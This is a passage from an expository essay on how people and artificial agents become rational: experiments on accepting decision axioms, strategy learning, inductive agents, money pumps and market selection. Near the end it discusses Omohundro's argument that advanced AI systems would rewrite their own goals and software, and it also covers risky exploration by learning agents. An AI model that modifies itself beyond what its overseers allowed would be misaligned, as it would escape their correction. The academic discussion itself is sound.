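Nielsen and Rehbeck tried this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates. Participants first saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries that paid between $0 and $30. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or preferred to choose themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity, for example, might later pick lottery A over B and B over C. If the experimenters then drew transitivity as the decision to be paid, the rule would give that person A rather than C. So participants had a financial reason to accept only the rules they wanted to follow.

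Six of the rules were standard axioms:

- Transitivity and independence, as in expected utility theory.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a possible outcome, replacing it in both with another shared outcome doesn't change which is better. Allais's choices violate this rule.
- Dominance: a lottery is better if it gives a higher chance of doing at least as well, whatever level of prize you consider.
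- Irrelevant alternatives: a lottery that you choose from three remains your choice when one of the others is removed.
- Consistency: you make the same choice whenever you face the same pair.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, including many known to produce violations. Finally, they saw each case where they had broken a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

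| Rule | People who accepted it | Violations by those people | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

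(In the remaining cases people both changed their choices and dropped the rule, or changed their choices and still broke it.)

Across all six rules, people changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, which is roughly what Savage thought of his own.

People who accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it than people who declined it. Those who accepted it broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who declined, a difference that could easily be chance. Three quarters of the people who accepted the independence axiom later violated it at least once. They may have agreed with the rule in the abstract without recognising the situations it applied to. If so, someone who adopts a rule by reasoning also needs to learn when it applies.

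### Agreement or compliance?

People could have accepted the axioms because an experimenter was offering them, or because they were happy to let a rule choose for them. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore included the opposite of each axiom, presented in the same way. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% of participants accepted these opposite rules, compared with about 85% for the axioms. This is good evidence that they weren't accepting any rule they were offered.

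The revisions are harder to interpret. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed their choices rather than dropping the axiom 79% of the time. For the opposite rules, the figure was 36%. So some people will change their choices to fit even an absurd rule they have accepted, but the axioms had more influence. People who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite could also compare the two and reconsider. Of those who dropped just one, 89% dropped the opposite.

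It is doubtful, however, that independence persuades people more than its opposite does. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people, mainly on this axiom. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% of violations too. Because the rates were equal, the revisions are little evidence of whether people find independence convincing.

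The online participants also answered ten puzzles that tempt people into a quick, wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). People who changed their choices to fit the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds, and people who dropped it after 41 seconds. The faster clicks may mean that the people who conformed had strong preferences, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or that they were deferring to the rule. One participant said they had found the choices that broke the rule the most troubling and had switched them all back. This person seems to have used the rule to get out of a difficult choice, which is a sensible reason to adopt a rule but doesn't require any view about its merits.

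Leaving a conflict unresolved is just as ambiguous. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. They were probably getting tired rather than becoming more opposed to the axioms.

### How well the result has held up

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data, giving equal weight to people who had made few violations and people who had made many. For each rule, they compared how often people revised their choices to fit the axiom and how often they revised them to fit its opposite. The difference was reliable only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. (Consistency might well have joined them, but only 5% of participants had accepted its opposite, too few for a useful comparison.)

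They then ran a preregistered replication online with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The pattern was the same but weaker. People corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, compared with about 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. Just over half of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them weren't reading very carefully.

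Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why independence does worse. People may understand it and reject it, as Allais did. Or it may be too complicated, since it involves mixing lotteries, and people may not see that they have broken it even when someone points it out. Only the first explanation involves a choice against the rule, because people who don't understand independence haven't yet had the chance to choose. The data don't separate the two explanations, and both kinds of people probably took part.

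Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had flattered the axioms. Next to their absurd opposites, the axioms were bound to look sensible, and nothing on the screen hinted at why anyone might want to break them. They removed the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" and used lotteries that could give people a reason to disobey. In one choice, the outcome depended on which of four events occurred:

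| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so lottery 1 is better by the dominance rule. But anyone who takes lottery 1 and ends up in the last column gets nothing and knows that lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that regret may prefer lottery 2.

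In the main analysis, with 237 people, the axioms were much less popular. Most people still accepted dominance (83%) and transitivity (68%), but only 40% accepted branch independence. Everyone could then revise any of their answers, including people who had never accepted an axiom or never broken one. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and choosing in line with it. They called it intentional if the person still broke the axiom at the end and didn't accept it. About a quarter of the 948 person-axiom pairs fell into one of these groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. Mistakes were as common as intentional violations only for dominance.

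This probably overstates how many people had considered and rejected the axioms. Someone can like a rule and still prefer to make their own choices, and a tired participant who declined the choice assistant and changed nothing would count as an intentional violator. Even so, the experiment shows that the results depend heavily on which choices people are given. For example, according to Bayle and colleagues, two of the three sets of lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck used to test transitivity contained an option that was clearly better, so most violations there were probably mistakes. When Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that were likely to cause regret, more people broke transitivity on purpose than by mistake.

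Argument therefore seems to work best when people have broken a simple rule for no particular reason. Most people accept transitivity and are glad to have such slips pointed out. They are divided over independence, and many keep Allais's choices after hearing the case against them. Those people are subjectively rational by Gilboa's definition, although their preferences are incoherent under expected utility theory. People who do revise have only entered a new choice on a screen. Their old preference may survive, as the theorems on reasoning suggest, and Savage still felt drawn to his original choice after revising it.

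### Learning which strategy works

People can also change their choices without hearing an argument. Herweg and colleagues review studies in which participants faced the same lotteries over several rounds or had a chance to revise earlier choices. Reconsidering tended to bring their choices closer to expected utility. But these were changes in particular choices, which a person could make without learning a new way of deciding.

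In *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies* (2006), Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested whether people learn ways of deciding. In one task, participants used six pieces of information, such as the quality of management, to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, and then found out whether they were right. A simple strategy is to use only the most informative item on which the companies differ, while a more laborious one is to weigh all six. Rieskamp and Otto arranged the companies so that the simple strategy did better for some participants and the laborious one for others.

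In their model, each strategy has a score, and people use a strategy in proportion to its share of the total. If weighing everything up has a score of 30 and the simple strategy has 10, a person uses the simple one a quarter of the time. If the simple strategy then earns 10 points on the next trial, its score rises to 20 and its use rises to 20/50, or 40%. People don't have to work out in advance which strategy is better, or even be able to describe the strategies.

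Participants improved substantially with feedback. In all four of Rieskamp and Otto's studies, after enough practice, participants' judgements were best predicted by the strategy that worked best in their environment. This is a fairly pure case of adopting a strategy through learning, since the experimenters set the rewards but never told anyone how to decide.

What people learn this way can also become a bad habit. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer (2006) had people play a stock market game in which one strategy paid best, then changed the game so that another did. Participants adapted well to the first version, but many kept using the old strategy in the second, even though they still got feedback and could earn money by switching.

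### Learning when and how to plan

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017) that people learn to predict, from the features of a problem, how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. They can therefore choose sensibly on problems they haven't seen before. If they only kept a running score for each strategy, they would have to start again with every new kind of problem. Learning to predict in this way is a learned version of the metareasoning that computer scientists build into programs.

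Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by teaching people two methods for sorting lists. One is quick when a list is already nearly in order, and the other is better for long, jumbled lists. After practising both, participants chose a method for each new list. They quickly learned to choose based on the list's length and disorder, which a single score for each method can't explain.

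Lieder and Griffiths call the standard behind this work resource rationality, which means making the best use of a mind's time and computing power. It's close to bounded optimality, but they apply it to people and try to explain people's strategies as good trade-offs between accuracy and effort. Someone can become more resource-rational while still using rules of thumb that sometimes violate expected utility theory.

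Planning is harder to study because most of it is invisible. Lieder's group uses a game in which players choose a route across a map and collect a reward or loss at each stop. The amounts are hidden, but players can click on a stop to reveal its amount for a small fee, so each click shows a step in their planning. Ruiqi He, Yash Raj Jain and Lieder found in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* that players quickly adjusted how much they planned based on the cost of planning and how much they could gain from it.

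People don't always find the best method on their own. In one version of the game, the largest rewards and losses come at the end of the route, so the best method is to inspect the possible final stops first and stop looking after finding an excellent one. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a computer tutor that commented on how people planned and made them wait after a poor click. Practice with this tutor improved people's planning more than conventional training did. They also did better on a harder planning task they hadn't practised, and they retained the benefit over time.

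In that experiment the designers had already calculated the best strategy, and people learned it because the tutor rewarded each step. The harder task was a similar planning game. Neither result shows whether someone who has learned to look at final destinations first would think further ahead about a pension, or become less prone to Allais's choices. People do apply what they learn from experience to new problems, but so far mainly to ones that resemble those they practised on.

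## Can learning from results produce a rational decision-maker?

Experiments show what people learn in a limited number of trials. Would an agent that had unlimited practice and learned only from its results end up choosing by expected utility?

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, one kind of agent would learn to decide rationally from its results. The agent starts with no view about which ways of deciding are good, tries them out, and relies on those whose results are at least as good as expected. In the long run it values a lottery at its expected reward, without being programmed to. The theory does not assume logical omniscience, and a computer could in principle run the agent.

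### Recommendations and promises

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it sees a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims only for the current round's reward. Oesterheld and colleagues leave undefined what reward the other options would have given, so the agent can learn only from the rewards it receives.

The agent also has a set of hypotheses about how to choose. A hypothesis is a program that picks an option (its recommendation) and forecasts the reward (its promise). One hypothesis might always recommend the first option on the list and promise 0.3, while another might calculate expected utilities and promise the highest. The set could contain every program that runs within some time limit.

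Promises are meant to prevent unfair comparisons between policies. In Rieskamp and Otto's model of strategy learning, a strategy's score rises with the points it earns, which can favor a worse policy. Suppose the agent chooses between two numbers each round and receives the one it picks. The numbers are 0.6 and 0.9 in easy rounds and 0.1 and 0.3 in hard ones. One policy always takes the highest number. Another takes the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest if none is above 0.5. The first policy is never worse, but if the agent tries it only in hard rounds and the other only in easy ones, the first will average 0.3 and the second 0.6. If policies make promises, the first can promise 0.9 in easy rounds and 0.3 in hard ones. Those promises will be correct whenever the agent tries it, so its results in hard rounds give the agent no reason to distrust it in easy ones.

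Let e(t) be the reward the agent expects in round t, r(t) the reward it receives, and h(t) the promise of a hypothesis h. The agent rejects h in any round where h(t) > e(t). It tests h by taking the option h recommends. The record of h is the sum of r(t) − h(t) over the tests of h so far.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

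- It does not overestimate: as the number of rounds grows, the average of e(t) − r(t) is at most zero in the limit.
- It covers every hypothesis in the set: either it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or the hypothesis's record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always expects 0 never overestimates, and one that always expects 1 never has to reject anything. Meeting both is hard because reliable hypotheses raise the agent's expectations, and its earnings then have to keep up with them.

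The second condition requires an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis to test it infinitely often. The agent does not have to test hypotheses that promise less than it already expects.

### A promise of 0.8 and a promise of 0.6

Suppose option a pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, and option b always pays 0.6. Hypothesis A recommends option a and promises 0.8, although the option pays only 0.5 on average. Hypothesis B recommends option b and promises 0.6.

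B's record stays at zero however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject B only finitely many times, and from some round on it must expect at least 0.6. Since it must not overestimate, it also has to earn at least 0.6 on average. If it takes option a in a fraction f of rounds, its average reward is

0.6 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f = 0.6 − 0.1f,

so f must shrink towards zero.

The agent can't go on expecting 0.8, because neither option gives that much on average. It therefore has to keep rejecting A, and it needs tests to justify this. Each test lowers A's record by 0.3 on average. The agent could test A in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 1,000 tests in the first million rounds. A's record would then be about −300. The agent would lose about 100 in rewards through testing, out of roughly 600,000. The tests never end, but they become so rare that the average loss per round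 approaches zero.

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues build one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth, and it bids its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and expects a reward equal to the bid. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. If A starts with 1.9 and B with 1, the first four rounds might go like this:

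| Round | A's wealth | A's bid | B's bid | Option taken | Reward | A's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | a | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | a | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | a | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | b | 0.6 | 0.5 |

B pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back, so it can keep winning forever. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round, which the table leaves out, so that A is still tested occasionally. If A receives 1/n in round n, its total allowance grows without limit, but more and more slowly. A must bid at least 0.6 to win and gets back 0.5 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. Its allowance over the first million rounds is about 14.4, which together with its initial 1.9 is enough for at most 163 wins on average.

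The auction takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the agent ran within the same time limit as the hypotheses, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and so never test it.

### Lotteries and digits of π

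The same reasoning explains why a BRIA comes to value lotteries correctly. Suppose one option is a lottery with an average reward of 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises 0.49 will gain 0.01 per test on average, so its record will rise in the long run and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent must therefore come to expect and earn at least 0.5. If an efficient program can calculate the average reward of every lottery on offer, the agent will almost certainly do at least as well in the long run as if it had always taken the best one.

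Such an agent would not choose between Allais's gambles as many people do. Suppose it faces his two pairs of gambles thousands of times, with rewards in proportion to the money. Gamble 1 pays $2,409 on average and gamble 2 pays $2,400, while gamble 3 pays $825 and gamble 4 pays $816. The agent will learn to take gambles 1 and 3. If its reward rose more slowly at higher amounts, it might learn to take 2 and 4 instead. But it won't settle on 2 and 3, the common human choice, unless the gambles in each pair give exactly the same average reward. This is only a weak argument against people who choose 2 and 3, because they expect to face each choice once and may not care about averages over thousands of rounds.

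Some quantities are deterministic but too hard for the agent to predict. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent can take a known payment x, which varies from round to round, or a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π (0 or 1). As far as anyone can tell, these digits behave like coin tosses. A BRIA will learn to bet on the digit when x is below 0.5 and to take x when it is above. The theorem requires that no rule simple enough for the agent to compute can pick out rounds in which the digits average above or below 0.5. Savage's bettor had to be certain of the digit, whereas this agent learns from experience to treat it as a gamble.

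### Two learners in a game

A BRIA's environment can include another BRIA. Suppose the two repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, and it guarantees at least 0.3, so each agent must average at least 0.3 in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable pair of BRIAs can come as close as we like to any pattern of play that gives both agents more than this minimum, including constant cooperation. They call this a folk theorem, after similar results in the theory of repeated games. Players in those results often cooperate because they fear later retaliation, but BRIAs ignore later rounds.

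The proof depends on choosing when the agents test hypotheses. Suppose both agents always expect 0.5. In 90% of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. In each remaining round, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 earns only 0.3 in its tests, so its record falls without limit and the agent may go on rejecting it. Both agents earn at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average, so their expectation of 0.5 is not an overestimate.

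Defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 1, but neither agent ever defects in one. The definition requires a rejected hypothesis to do badly in its tests, but those tests need not be typical. Cooperation here depends on the two agents having compatible testing schedules, and the theorem does not explain how agents with different designers would arrive at them.

### Logical induction

The auction resembles an earlier method for forming beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities daily as a slow process produces proofs. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can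 make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the reasoner gives both a sentence and its negation a probability of 60%. A trader can sell a share in each for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1, whichever turns out to be true. If the reasoner kept making such mistakes in a pattern that an efficient program could spot, the trader's profits would grow forever. A logical inductor must therefore stop making them, often long before anyone proves or refutes the sentences.

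Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some logical inductors are computable, and that their probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. If distant decimal digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to any such digit being a 7. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests that an agent could also use a logical inductor to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it, before finding a proof either way.

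A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that calculating expected utilities from its probabilities fails because the agent would need to know what would happen if it took options that it doesn't take. A proof can settle a bet about π whatever the agent does, whereas a BRIA can check a promise only by acting on it. However, a BRIA isn't guaranteed to have coherent beliefs. Its choices between lotteries come to fit expected utility, but this is as-if rationality unless the hypotheses it follows actually calculate expected utilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs.

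### Long delays and fatal experiments

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could choose terribly for its first billion rounds and still be a BRIA, as long as it did well afterwards. The theory also offers little help with choices that are unlike any others, such as whether to emigrate. Because a BRIA looks only at the current round, it would learn to spend its savings for a reward of 0.9 today, even if investing them would make it better off for years.

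Researchers can sometimes prove how fast an agent learns, but only for much narrower problems. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner whose hypotheses describe its environment only partly, leaving an adversary to fill in the rest. They compare it with an agent that knows the true hypothesis and picks the option with the best worst case. In one special case, they give an efficient learner whose total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so over 100 times as many rounds, its average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

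Kosoy and Pathak allow partial descriptions because the usual theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. This assumption can fail when learners face each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the set may be too complicated to belong to it. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out. A BRIA doesn't need a true hypothesis, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the hypotheses in its set.

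Learning by experiment can also be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent certain to learn to act optimally in any computable environment will eventually destroy itself or become incapacitated. They count an agent as incapacitated if it has lost every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action gives near-perfect rewards forever.

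The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. If it gave up on some course of action, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent can't rule this out, because an environment that worked this way would have looked exactly the same until then. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7% (0.99^500). As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he had to accept that he might be missing out.

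BRIAs have a similar problem, though the theorem is not about them. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.6 per round and has a lever that would break it for good. If a hypothesis keeps recommending the lever and promising 0.9, a BRIA must eventually pull it. All its later rewards will be 0, but it can still be a BRIA because both conditions depend only on the rewards it actually receives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same criticism of optimality in the limit, which gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps because every action is equally good once the agent is in one.

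An agent could stop exploring when it judged the risk too great. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, although it means giving up the guarantee. They also design an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and it asks less and less often. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor. But it is only as safe as the mentor's behaviour, and it can't use this method to find a mentor.

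### Who chose the learning rule?

The designer of a BRIA decides what counts as a reward, which hypotheses the agent considers and how it tests them, but the agent's experience determines which hypotheses it ends up following. If two copies of the same agent faced different problems, one could come to rely on quick habits and the other on long calculations. Oesterheld and colleagues see this adoption through learning as the main difference from bounded optimality, where the designer chooses the program. Relying on learning also allows them to give a general recipe for building BRIAs.

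The agent has not adopted the learning rule itself, and it can't even test the rule as one of its hypotheses, because the rule takes more computing time than any hypothesis may use. But a hypothesis can be a simpler learner. If that learner's promises were met, the agent might follow it in almost every round and use the original auction only to check on it. So an agent may in practice learn in a way its designer never specified, although the designer's rule still determines whether it keeps learning that way.

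The agent doesn't choose its rewards either. It would learn to pursue cruel or pointless rewards just as well, and nothing in the theory leads it to ask whether they are worth having. Since the rewards are numbers from the start, it also never has to turn conflicting preferences into a single ranking, which is the problem Broomean reasoners face.

### Selection among agents

The hypotheses in a BRIA's auction compete for wealth somewhat like firms in a market. But a BRIA survives the failure of a hypothesis and chooses differently afterwards. When a firm fails, other firms replace it, and the market may come to look more rational even though no firm has changed how it decides.

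Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look as if they had planned well, but they were lucky. Similarly, plants grow on the sunny side of a building because leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Alchian argued that markets select firms in this way, whatever their owners were trying to do. An economist can then predict which kinds of firm will be common without assuming that anyone calculated correctly.

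*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) describes an experiment in which a market produced orderly results even without selecting among its traders. Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. As long as the programs could not trade at a loss, they achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. A later article, *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, objects that the programs were more rational than they seemed, because a trader that never accepts a loss can only improve its position.

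But selection doesn't reliably favour expected utility maximisers. Alchian points out that a firm only needs to make a profit and beat its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Blume and Easley (2006) find in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that if traders are otherwise alike and can insure against every risk, markets favour those who learn by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities) and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth. This result can fail without such complete markets.

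*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which maximising profits can even cause a firm to fail. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to investors keeps a certain amount of capital and pays out everything above it, because extra capital would earn too little. Eventually, a run of losses uses up that capital and the firm fails. If the chance of this were 2% each year, only about 13% of such firms would last a century. A firm that pays out less than it earns can build up reserves and may survive forever. After a long time, practically all surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profits.

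People can also learn from selection by copying the survivors. Alchian thinks that many business conventions, such as standard markups, began as imitations of successful firms. A manager who copies a competitor's pricing rule adopts it because of its results, but those results are the competitor's and may have been luck. To illustrate such luck, Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses their lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and in each of them one player has been ahead the whole time.

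## Does the risk of exploitation give an agent a reason to become coherent?

A firm that fails can't learn from its failure, but an agent that could foresee losses might notice that its own preferences expose it to them, and change those preferences before anyone took advantage.

The standard argument that incoherent preferences expose an agent to exploitation is the money pump. Donald Davidson and two colleagues published an early version in 1955. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where a dean offers a new professor three contracts. The professor prefers the first contract to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and pays the dean $20 for each change. After three changes, the professor has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

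### Paying to go round in circles

Take the agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and so can't reach a coherent ranking by reasoning. Suppose it holds a ticket to Cardiff and will pay $1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiff | Amsterdam | $1 |
| 2 | Amsterdam | Bangkok | $2 |
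| 3 | Bangkok | Cardiff | $3 |

Every swap looked like an improvement, but the agent now has its original ticket and is $3 poorer.

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid this by working backwards. It sees that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with the Cardiff ticket and $3 poorer. It would rather keep the Amsterdam ticket, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second, having paid $1 for a ticket it prefers.

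Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on agents with foresight. The trader makes up to three offers, and trading ends as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to keep the Cardiff ticket.
2. Swap Cardiff for Bangkok, free.
3. Swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, free.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would take Amsterdam. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and it would take Bangkok. So at the first offer it is choosing between Bangkok and Cardiff at a cost of $1, and it pays. It could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers. By adding more rounds, a trader could in principle extract over $1,000,000, as long as small payments never change the agent's preferences.

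*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains that an earlier pump for agents with foresight worked only if they trusted themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. In the new pump, the rational choice at each step ends the trading, so the agent needs to trust itself only as long as it has made no mistakes.

The pump still depends on other assumptions. The trader has to know the agent's preferences and have the tickets to offer. The agent must be willing to pay something for what it prefers, and must consider only the options still ahead of it, so it can't resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Its preferences must also stay fixed. Gustafsson holds them fixed because he wants to show that the preferences themselves are irrational. But an agent that is wondering whether to become coherent can change its preferences, and the pump shows what will happen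 to it if it doesn't.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems would make this change for themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, contains the main steps:

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
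2. A powerful enough system can change its own software or hardware. Such changes affect everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to make good ones and avoid bad ones.
3. To make sure that later changes serve its present goals, the system has to work out what those goals are. If they conflict, it also has to decide how to weigh them against each other, and a utility function does this.
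4. A system that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything by its own values.
5. Wasted resources make almost any goal harder to achieve, so the system has a reason to remove these weaknesses if doing so isn't too expensive.
6. The system will therefore represent its goals as a utility function and come close to maximising expected utility.

An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even without a dishonest trader. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste time and petrol driving between them. Omohundro thinks competitors help push agents towards coherence, because they have an incentive to find and exploit each other's irrationality. But markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, whereas a system that examined its own design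 could look for all its weaknesses.

The agent would then be adopting coherence in a strong sense, since it would see the case for coherence and rebuild itself accordingly. The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth steps. Critics have questioned whether every departure from expected utility exposes an agent to losses from exploitation, and whether those losses would be large enough to make the agent change.

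### From a weakness to a motive

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied predictions about AI, accepts that a system could become coherent in the way Omohundro describes, because each step would help it achieve its goal. He doubts that Omohundro has shown that most systems would. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but doesn't imply that other agents will want to satisfy them.

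Armstrong gives several reasons why an agent might not want to become an expected utility maximiser. No real agent can calculate the expected utility of everything it might do, so it would get only part of the benefit. An agent that didn't fully understand itself might also leave something important out of its utility function. It would then sacrifice that thing for the smallest gain in what the function includes, and might never get it back.

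An agent can also be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they seldom keep paying for trades that obviously lead back to where they started. An expected utility maximiser would want to eliminate even small avoidable losses, but an agent that isn't one yet may not mind them. Members of a group might even agree to tolerate some irrationality in order to get along.

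Armstrong points to people as evidence against Omohundro's view, since few of them try to become expected utility maximisers. Omohundro's defenders reply that people can't rewrite their own minds, an obstacle that most AI systems would not face. Someone who gives up some mental sharpness for pleasure isn't a counterexample either, because Omohundro regards rationality as a means, and people often trade means for ends.

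These replies weaken the evidence from people but do not resolve the worry about lost values. Omohundro himself warns that a system should think carefully before changing itself, because a subtle change in its goals could ruin its whole future by its present standards. A cautious system might therefore make small repairs, such as dropping one preference from a circular set, and put off writing down everything it cares about.

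Later writers make weaker claims. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a "coherence pressure" on any agent whose choices can thwart its preferences, but allows that it may often be too weak to matter. Levine suggests that competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers, since those that trade in circles become poorer. Such competition would make these agents more common without any agent having to choose to become coherent.

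### Is every agent already coherent?

Another objection is that redescribing the options, which can make Allais's choices coherent, can do the same for circular preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, in which case it got what it wanted each time for a penny. More generally, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, so the prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour.

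Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an argument can be informative without ruling anything out, if it makes some behaviours more likely than others. She also distinguishes being coherent from behaving in a way an observer could explain as coherent. The difference depends on what the agent believes and prefers.

This seems a good answer for an agent that is examining itself. If it wanted each fruit in turn, it has nothing to correct. But if it only wanted the best fruit and ends up with its first apple and three fewer pennies, it has lost money for nothing, even if a contrived utility function fits its choices. The objection has more force when the aim is to predict what an unfamiliar AI system will do. Bales concludes that a useful prediction needs independent evidence about what the system is likely to want, and that this evidence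 may be more informative than the claim about expected utility.

### Preferences with gaps

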